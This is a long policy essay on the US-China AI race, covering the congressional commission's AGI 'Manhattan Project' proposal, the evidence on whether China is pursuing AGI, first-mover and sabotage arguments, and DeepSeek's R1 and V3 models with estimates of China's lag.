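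More recent examples included a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which Chinese soldiers took to an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, and an influence operation that Microsoft had traced across 175 websites and 58 languages. The commission also expected the Chinese army to run into difficulties. The army lacks data from real wars to train its systems on, and one scholar thought that Xi Jinping would follow his own preferences over a machine's advice in a crisis.

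This documented evidence gives the Pentagon a reason to buy and test such systems faster, as Wang and Kitchen had urged in 2023. It gives Congress much less reason to pay for AGI, because drones, target recognition and fake news sites don't depend on it. The commission also observed that national security probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that commercial AI does. If so, China could equip its army with useful AI while its companies were still short of chips, and an American lead in the largest models would do little to prevent it.

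### The claim that China is racing towards AGI

On the day the commission published its report, Jacob Helberg, a commission member and senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Tong's Reuters article included no evidence from him for this, so it is treated here as an assertion.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. In the technology chapter, the commission never uses the term in the AI section (pages 180 to 206) or in its summary of the implications for the United States. It does describe China's 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030 and the more recent AI+ program for using AI in industry. These could be part of a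 race to human-level AI, but they don't show that China is in one.

Lovely did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing. Lovely did get one detail wrong, the number of endnotes. Obsolete gives 344 for the whole report, but this chapter alone has more than 620. If anything, the higher count makes the omission more striking, because the commission was plainly willing to cite sources.

Lovely also listed mistakes that suggested to him that the authors were out of their depth, and the chapter contains all of them:

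- The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT began with a model called GPT-3.5.
- It compares ChatGPT, an application, with GPT-4, a model that runs inside it.
- It calls OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company.
- It writes that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey.
- It defines AGI in two incompatible ways.

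One reader objected that these were nitpicks, since a person can know few technical details and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That is fair about the first four, none of which changes the estimates of China's lag, which came from people who knew the field. But it is a poor defense of the definition, because that is the only statement of what the project was supposed to achieve.

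The same reader raised a better objection, that if China's leaders had decided to race, they would probably have done so recently and in private, so a public plan from 2017 is a poor guide to their thinking. The Manhattan Project itself was so secret that Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until he became president. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

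The lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI program in the commission's report doesn't count against the existence of one, because the pages on AI give no sign that anyone at the commission looked. The commission also receives classified briefings, so Helberg, who was a member, may have known something he couldn't publish. But the commission offered no public support for his claim in the report.

Large secret projects leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A Chinese race to AGI would need huge numbers of chips in a few places and perhaps the country's best researchers, some of whom would stop publishing. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize its computing power. This is evidence against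 a state-led crash program, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effort or an intention to start a crash program later.

Lovely added another reply to the article, from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern drew on the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time believer in China's technological rise, who was reporting from Shanghai and Beijing on meetings with investors, researchers and officials. Gwern understood Hsu to have found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in starting one. According to Gwern's account, the people Hsu met were confident that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it a few years later and sell it more cheaply.

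Hsu's own account in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* includes a less relaxed picture. Hsu mentions national plans to build data centers, supply them with power and make the chips at home, and a belief that China is "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI". Wanting to stay close is different from wanting to be first, but it is still an intention to compete, so the Chinese effort would probably grow if the American one did.

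Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI project, but American agencies found no evidence of it, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. That finding is stronger evidence than the commission's silence because the agencies had a specific claim to check, but it concerns a much earlier date. Nearly a year after the commission's report, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of an escalating race to AGI misleading, arguing that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

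### The missile gap

Lovely compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Those warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a large military build-up. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens.

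The closest match to the comparison in Obsolete is a talk that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, gave in Washington that November, in which he warned of a "compute gap". Within days, the commission reported that the United States led in computing power. The commission's own chapter is a poor match because it said that China was behind, and page 181 listed the United States as the leader in most of the building blocks of AI.

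Helberg's claim falls somewhere between the two. Like the missile gap, it was an alarming statement about a rival, made without evidence and in support of a costly program. But it concerned China's intentions, which satellites cannot photograph the way they can missiles. It is therefore harder to refute or support than the missile gap was.

By about 1970 the missile gap had become real, and the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians can argue over how much the American build-up contributed, but a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race. Several of Lovely's readers feared the same result with China. One thought that China had not been racing up to then, and that American behavior would help decide whether it began.

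### Whether the first country would stay first

In the chapter's opening paragraph, the commission claims that whichever country leads in key technologies, above all those with "first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power and reap the benefits "far into the 21st century". It cites no source for this there. Later it cites a Goldman Sachs paper for AI's potential to reshape global power, and a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey's figure doesn't show how much of that gain the first country would keep.

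Helberg told Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit" rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, but the country that exploits a technology may not be the one that invented it. China invented gunpowder, and European states later used it to build empires. If the advantage goes to the country that puts AI to work fastest, being first to build AGI may be the wrong goal.

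A more ambitious theory would justify the commission's project. Transformer recounts that after ChatGPT appeared, many people in Washington came to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever had it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. According to this theory, the first country to build AGI would use it to do AI research, producing a better system that does the research even faster. The country would then turn its growing lead into weapons, defenses and wealth that no rival could match.

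If the United States builds AGI one year before China, and AGI makes research five times as fast, the United States will have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time China has AGI. If China's research then speeds up by the same factor, China will stay one year behind, with each year still worth five at the old rate. Whether this gap is decisive depends on what the research produces. A defense against nuclear missiles would be decisive, while better chatbots and cheaper drugs would barely affect China's ability to defend itself.

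The calculation also depends on China having to make its own discoveries. If its spies copied the trained model in the first month, the lead would shrink from a year to a few weeks. The United States might still benefit from having more chips, because a country with a tenth of the computing power can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. So the first-mover argument supports security and control of computing power at least as strongly as it supports speed. Yasheng Huang, a management professor whom the commission quotes in a footnote, thought China "incredibly good at scaling an existing invention" but weak at breakthroughs. If Huang is right, being first would protect the United States only while it could keep the invention from China.

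The United States once held a monopoly on a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. It lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and Soviet spies helped to end it. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern uses this history to ask what the winner of an AI race would do. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. That might have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern wants supporters of an AI race to say which comparable steps they would really take, whether cyberattacks on Chinese labs, air strikes or a deal, and thinks a real policy debate can't begin until they do.

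There are two possible answers to Gwern's question. The first is that AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might design better versions of itself, so an AI lead could grow in a way that the nuclear lead never did. The second is a plan that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024. A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. They would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that gave up authoritarian rule, and face the rest with a superior military. This plan assumes that the Chinese leadership would not do anything drastic as it saw its defeat approaching.

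Several 2025 papers address that difficulty. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, from May, distinguishes between two meanings of "winning", which are that the United States would end the race stronger than China and that it would end up better off than if it had never raced. The United States could achieve the first without the second, since an arms race can leave both sides worse off. China might try to hinder the American project, start one of its own or, in an extreme case, strike first to stop the United States from acquiring such power.

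In 2023, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both cited competition with China to argue that the United States should move quickly on AI. In March 2025, they and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI. They expected rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeded, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, attacks on data centers. Their argument uses the high stakes claimed for AGI as a reason to reject the commission's proposal. A modest advantage would give the United States little reason for a crash program, while the prospect of permanent American dominance would give China an overwhelming reason to stop one.

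*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives the government a larger role. It reports a year's work on how a national project could succeed or fail, based on interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. It links the growing calls for government involvement to the need to secure frontier research, and warns that setting up and protecting a national project "wouldn't be easy". This case seems stronger than the commission's. American labs need better protection if China is willing to steal their research, whether or not it is racing towards AGI. But the government could require that protection without also paying the companies to go faster.

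### What became of the proposal

Congress had not created such a project by 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Launching the Genesis Mission". Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and said the country was in a race for global technology dominance. The order otherwise has little in common with the commission's plan. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models on them, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. It treats AI as a tool for scientists, sets no goal of reaching AGI, and does not name China.

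Administration officials also disagreed about whether AGI was close enough to race for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Helberg, who had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state.

Meanwhile, private companies supplied the money. Brookings added up the plans of four large technology firms, which expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion today. Spending on this scale makes it hard to argue that American AI was short of funds, which weakens the case for the contracts the commission wanted. It does not weaken the case for the priority rating, because money does not shorten the queue for electrical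 transformers. Helberg had already named energy as a major bottleneck in 2024, and he gave faster permits for data centers as an example of how the government could help.

In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission asked Congress for a national initiative in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense. Some members, including Kuiken, still supported the earlier AGI goal. In a March 2026 staff paper for the commission, Luong examined what Chinese officials mean by "general AI", which the 2024 chapter had not addressed. She concluded that they mean something quite different from the AGI that the commission had asked Congress to race for.

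## What is known of China's aims in AI

Jacob Helberg gave Reuters no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, but the Chinese government publishes a great deal about its plans for AI, and Chinese executives talk freely about theirs. These statements are relevant to three separate questions: whether China wants to lead in AI, whether it wants to build AGI first, and whether it would use a lead to harm others. Americans who argue for beating China often cite evidence on the first question as if it answered all three.

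### The 2017 plan

China's 2030 target for AI comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), Chinese AI should reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". Before then, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates) in 2030.

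This wording is stronger than the usual American paraphrase, "a world leader", because a country can become the world's primary center only by passing whoever holds that position now. OpenAI's sentence about a party "determined to overtake us by 2030" therefore has a documented basis. The State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition and said that China should build a "first-mover advantage" in it. The plan makes it clear that the Chinese government wants to lead.

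The goal of becoming a center of AI innovation is much weaker evidence of a plan to build AGI first. A center of innovation is a place with leading companies, researchers and laboratories, and most of the State Council's targets for 2030 were of that kind, covering industrial output, training centers, laws and the use of AI throughout the economy. China could meet all of these targets without building AGI, or build AGI and still miss several.

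The plan mentions general AI in a box listing eight lines of basic research, but translators disagree about the phrase. DigiChina translates it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, translates it as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and points out that it appears only once, in passing (Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*). Even if Chan's translation is right, the phrase describes one research topic among dozens.

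The State Council came closer to a human-level goal in its section on hybrid intelligence, where it called for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". These systems combine people and machines, and the State Council set no date for achieving them.

The government did not fund the plan at the level a crash program needs. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a believer and a skeptic about a Chinese race to AGI, the accompanying "AI megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* recounts that the plan's translators read it differently. In one reading, it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot"; in another, it was a bureaucratic maneuver by the officials who drafted it.

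### What Beijing has emphasized since

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who run the Communist Party, stressed the development of "general AI" after one of its meetings. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI. A later article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained what they meant by it. ChinaTalk and Chan both cite the article as a sign that the leaders meant only AI that can do many tasks instead of one.

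The article only partly supports them. In Chan's translation, it says general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. In English, "strong AI" usually means AI at the human level. Luong is right that the Chinese term need not imply this, but the article, published in the party's newspaper, came close to saying that it does. It also described general AI as in its "early stages", which does not suggest that anyone in the leadership expected it soon.

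The government's main AI program since then has aimed to spread the use of AI. Premier Li Qiang mentioned the "AI+" initiative in his annual report in 2024, and the State Council expanded it in August 2025. The targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are a penetration rate of 70 percent in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer reports that the State Council's document does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

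Self-reliance was the strongest theme of the Politburo study session on AI that Xi Jinping led in April 2025. Xi called for basic software and hardware that would be "autonomous and controllable", and told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". This competitive language supports the claim that China wants to lead. But Xi didn't mention AGI, according to Chan, and he also asked for systems to monitor AI risks, warn of them early and respond to emergencies.

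In July 2025, within days of the White House's Action Plan, Li Qiang announced a global governance plan in Shanghai that emphasized safety and international cooperation. The Wire China quotes its call for "global solidarity" in developing AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Such a statement is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what China would do under pressure. Better evidence is the government's decision in 2023 to make Baidu wait months for a license before it could offer Ernie Bot to the general public, even as ChatGPT was spreading around the world. Officials were probably more worried about political control than about accidents, but a government that cared above all about speed would not have imposed the delay.

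The five-year plan that the national legislature adopted in March 2026 covers all of these themes and adds artificial general intelligence (AGI). It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "exploring" as a hedge and suggests that Beijing either isn't convinced that larger models are the only route to AGI or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. The plan's brain science projects also include a brain-inspired general intelligence system.

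*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post about the clause, acknowledges that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The rest of the plan's material on AI is mainly about applying it. According to AI Safety in China, many phrases repeat the AI+ document almost word for word, and the planners want general-purpose models and specialized industrial models to develop in parallel.

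By contrast, the plan promises "extraordinary measures" for chips and other weak points. It is also more confident in tone than its predecessor. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly wanted not to be "too far behind the US". Beijing's wish to lead seems to have grown as Chinese companies caught up.

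### Companies and institutes that name AGI as their goal

Chinese executives state their aims much less cautiously than Chinese officials do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". He used the English abbreviation, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie of Zhipu spoke of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world".

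Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, made the strongest claims about AGI, in a speech in September 2025. He defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said that the industry now regarded it as a certainty. He said that "artificial superintelligence", which would improve itself, would follow. The same theory leads some Americans to think that a small lead in AI could become permanent.

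Some of China's most important AI companies say they want AGI, in the sense that OpenAI or Anthropic would use the word. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that DeepSeek is not the only one. It translates an account by Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), of how a company might get there. In his account, the developer first builds a "brain" that handles language and images, then gives it hands and feet so that it can act in the world. The system then keeps training on the results of its actions.

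These statements warrant the same skepticism as American ones. Wu sells cloud computing, and he told investors and customers that AGI would create the largest industry in the world. Others in China disagree. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles" (Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*).

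Spending is a rough measure of how far the companies act on their words. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. That is about $17 billion a year, compared with Amazon's capital spending of $78 billion in 2024. The difference shows that Alibaba is trying to do less than its American rivals, or can afford less. Wu may still have been sincere, since Alibaba may want more than it can pay for.

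The Chinese state also supports work on AGI directly. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), under Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Researchers at CSET found that BIGAI "aims openly" at AGI and that Zhu's record gives the project credibility. The University of Science and Technology of China has opened an AGI research center, and Chongqing has its own institute. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", wording close to what national planners adopted three years later.

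BIGAI has chosen not to build giant language models. Zhu thinks that real general intelligence needs a body, or at least a world to act in. This doubt about language models is widespread enough in China that *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines it. A companion paper, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes how state-funded institutes pursue other routes to AGI. Researchers in Wuhan want AI to learn in interactive environments, an effort that The Washington Times (2025) reports is among the country's most aggressive.

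China's modest computing clusters are weak evidence that it has no interest in AGI if the state's favored scientists don't believe that AGI requires a cluster of 100,000 chips. The lack of such a cluster may still reduce those scientists' chances of success. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate replies that many research programs in the history of AI were meant to lead to AGI and failed.

### Where the specialists disagree

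William Hannas, who once ran the CIA's analysis of published Chinese science, is the best-known advocate of the view that China is pursuing AGI. His group at CSET examined Chinese research papers and concluded that the country is "moving toward broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy" (CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”*). It also found that many credible Chinese scholars take the pursuit of AGI seriously and work under a mandate to win a first-mover advantage. A later CSET article, which Daily Planet reposted, accepts that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but says China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

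In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025), Matthew Johnson makes the stronger claim that AGI is a "top-priority project" for the party and that specialists are wrong to see wide use of AI and frontier research as alternatives. In this account, applications bring in money and political support, and frontier research gives China a technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Local governments tried out AGI programs from 2020, and central authorities then adopted them.

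Johnson is right that Chinese policy pairs applications with basic research. The 2026 plan, published five months after the article, includes a clause on AGI, which fits the prediction that language from local policies would move up to the national level. The claim about priority is weaker, because it depends on counting things as AGI that the texts don't call AGI. Johnson describes the AI+ program's passages on agents and scientific models as "AGI-adjacent", and reads Xi's speech of April 2025 as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. A reader who does not already think that Beijing wants AGI could read the same passages as a plan to sell more software to factories.

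Most of the specialists whose views appear here lean the other way, though they don't all say the same thing:

- **Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh**, of the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top. With Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, he later wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.
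- **Kyle Chan** told a House committee, in his *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026), that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve other industries.
- **Matt Sheehan**, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.
- **Graham Webster**, of Stanford, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, finds little in Chinese discussions like the American story of one heroic lab that carries humanity into a new era.

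Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to say first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Hannas's group mostly studies scientists and institutes, while Chan mostly studies what the central government orders and pays for. Both can be right, because a state can fund AGI research for decades without racing to finish first. Chan himself lists BIGAI and other state-run AGI laboratories. His statement to Congress about policymakers' goals was stronger than this evidence supports, since the 2026 plan he cited does include AGI as something to explore.

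Whether China's leadership has made AGI an urgent goal is disputed. Budgets suggest that it had not by early 2025. When the industry ministry included general AI in a funding round, it asked for data centers with 1,024 advanced chips and grouped the subject with humanoid robots and the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that sum also covers robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the largest clusters, but their owners spread them among many small sites.

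Secrecy makes China's aims hard to establish. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no insight into Chinese defense work. Chan looks for actions that would be hard to hide. He reasons that a government sprinting to develop AI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, taken control of the big companies' data centers and stopped those companies from giving away their best models. The Chinese government was doing none of these things in February 2026.

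The evidence about data centers is the strongest of the three. Caution over American chips is also consistent with a government that expects a long contest and wants suppliers it can trust. Open release helps companies that are behind attract users, so it may show only that they are behind. It has also become a less certain sign. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes press reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced Chinese models, although laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to close them.

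Current evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI and that the state gives some support to AGI research. The claim that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI first is an undocumented inference from China's general ambition, and the specialists who have looked for direct evidence have mostly found other priorities.

### What China might do with a lead

The claim about China's intent usually implies that China would use its lead in AI against others. Chinese AI policy partly supports this. In 2017 the State Council wanted AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to maintain social stability. This plainly describes surveillance, which would harm Chinese people first.

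The same plan called for AI to strengthen national defense and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. The 2026 plan continues this and, according to the defense publisher Janes, gives priority to the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more autonomous weapons and vehicles. The Pentagon has similar ambitions, and wanting better weapons doesn't show how a government would use them. China's claim to Taiwan, which it has never promised to pursue only by peaceful means, is better evidence of that than anything in its AI plans. Someone who fears a war over Taiwan has good reason to worry about Chinese military AI, whether or not Beijing cares about AGI.

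OpenAI's warning about a world run on "autocratic" AI concerns influence more than force. The Jamestown Foundation similarly argues that Beijing wants to bind powerful models to the party's rule and then shape how other countries use them. China does seek such influence. In July 2026 it launched a world AI cooperation organization with 29 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai, and no major Western democracy joined. But the organization mainly offers infrastructure and training to poorer countries, and Asia Society reports that Xi presented AI there as a public good. Its founding doesn't establish whether customers for cheap Chinese AI would lose any freedom, which depends on factors such as whether they can modify the models or switch to others.

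Chinese officials deny hostile aims. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Governments with hostile aims also issue such denials, so this one does not show what China intends. The third question remains unanswered, and more documents about AI are unlikely to answer it.

### Whether American race talk could start a Chinese race

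Ó hÉigeartaigh also objects to the race story because he sees it as a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. If American leaders keep announcing that they will reach AGI first and use it to dominate, Chinese leaders may decide that they must get there first. Other critics make a similar argument about military AI, where each side's preparations justify the other's, according to He and Heeks's review of writing on an "AI cold war".

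The State Council justified the 2017 plan partly by pointing out that "the world's major developed countries" had made AI a national strategy and were trying to take the initiative. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the plan's publication. Each government thus saw the other's policy as a reason to compete. But these policies concerned leadership in AI generally, and came several years before either government talked much about AGI.

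China had wanted to lead the semiconductor industry since at least 2014, but Chan testified that American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, "sent shockwaves" through the party and state. Beijing responded with what he calls a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make nearly the whole supply chain Chinese. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent.

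Those figures partly reflect the controls, which kept Nvidia from selling its best products. They are also evidence about the effects of American actions, not of the American rhetoric that the argument concerns. The controls would have alarmed Beijing even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race, and the Commerce Department barely mentioned one when it announced them.

There is little evidence about the effect of American rhetoric alone. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 where a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is plausible, but it is only one remark. China's next five-year plan, which came eight months later, also has more on AI safety than the previous one.

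The AGI clause in that plan could be a reaction to the commission's call for an American AGI project, which came 16 months earlier. But DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and lobbying by Chinese scientists would explain the clause just as well, and Beijing's city government had already used similar words in 2023. No Chinese official in these sources cites American talk of a race as the reason.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's two arguments are also in some tension. American companies and officials have talked loudly about beating China to AGI since 2023. If China was still not racing in late 2025, as he and Loke wrote, then more than two years of such talk had not been enough to start a race. The talk may take longer to have that effect, or may matter only once Chinese leaders believe that AGI is near. They would then have to guess what the United States meant to do with it, and the many American documents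 promising dominance would be obvious evidence.

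## DeepSeek and the size of the Chinese lag, January 2025 onwards

The argument for beating China also depends on Chinese developers being close behind, and at the end of 2024 the usual estimate was still that they trailed by a year or more. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the full version of o1, the first well-known model of this kind, only the month before. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would keep needing so many of its chips.

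### What R1 and V3 showed

By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on competition mathematics problems, against 79.2 for o1, and 49.2 percent on a test of repairing real software, against 48.9. On graduate-level science questions, o1 had a small lead, 75.7 percent to 71.5. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results rather than testing o1 itself, so differences of a point or less mean little.

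Outside measurement mostly supports this. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The full o1 scores 142.28, R1 scores 139.33, and the preview of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024 scores 135.25. The margins of error for R1 and the full o1 overlap.

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the method, it first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek trained the model again on the better outputs, along with ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless. The company published this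 method and R1's weights, whereas OpenAI had kept both secret for o1. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 and check the claims, as the American government later did.

The figure in the headlines, about $5.6 million, is the training cost of V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million hours of chip time, of which 2.664 million went to the main training run. That run took less than two months on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which brings the total cost to $5.576 million.

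DeepSeek said the $5.6 million left out its earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of 2,048 chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars, as well as the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000. The figure is therefore the cost of repeating one training run for somebody who already knows exactly what to do and can rent the machines. It is not comparable to an American company's yearly budget, though many people made that comparison in January 2025.

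The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put the model's size and training data into a general formula for the computing time that training requires and got about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. V3's design followed the known relation between computing power and results, but it still saved a lot of computing time by the standards of the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta had spent 30.84 million hours on Llama 3.1 405B, which was eleven times as many and on better chips, yet the model was no better than V3.

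DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip connections and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the Commerce Department closed the loophole in October 2023. So V3 shows what a skilled Chinese company could do with hardware that the first American rule allowed.

### Four lessons from one release

Within weeks, Americans had drawn at least four incompatible or unrelated lessons from R1, one of which was that the chip controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* presents a moderate version of this view, that controls "cannot completely prevent" a country from building models near the frontier, and V3 is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence that the controls made no difference, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with as many of the best chips as it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was never the company's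 problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang may have exaggerated the difficulty, but he had no obvious reason to make the US controls look effective.

Others concluded that the controls worked but had come too late. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly to be expected as training gets cheaper every year, and that they made the controls more important. The dates are consistent with this reading, since V3 ran on chips from before the loophole closed, but confirming it would require evidence that the lag grew as those chips aged.

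The third lesson was that the United States must cut regulation. OpenAI cited R1 in the same letter to the White House that requested relief from state laws. R1 supports the letter's claim about Chinese capability, but it has little bearing on the claim about the burden of regulation. DeepSeek caught up with American companies that faced almost no AI laws, while its own public chatbot had to satisfy Chinese censors. R1 therefore fits poorly with the view that regulation decides who leads.

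Finally, there were calls for more security, which covered several different concerns. In February, two members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. The argument for a ban was that the app stored users' data in China, which mattered however good the model was. Some wanted American laboratories better protected against theft, though nothing about R1 indicated that DeepSeek had stolen a model. Anthropic worried about what an attacker could learn from R1, and reported its own safety tests to the White House in March. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, a separate dispute that needs its own evidence.

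### Counting the months

An analyst turns test scores into a lag by picking an index, finding the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model, and counting the time between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.22 in Epoch AI's data. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, with 150.00. The lag is 173 days, or a little under six months.

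Kimi K2.5's lag is different on Artificial Analysis's index. It had the same score there that January as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December. If no earlier American model had reached that score, the lag was 47 days.

A second method is to start from an American model and count the time until a Chinese one catches up. By the same Epoch AI scores, Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o3, which had been available to the public since 16 April 2025, more than nine months earlier. This method gives longer lags because American scores rise in jumps. A Chinese model that scores just below o3 gets credit under the first method for beating the American models before o3, but the second method keeps counting until a Chinese model matches o3 itself.

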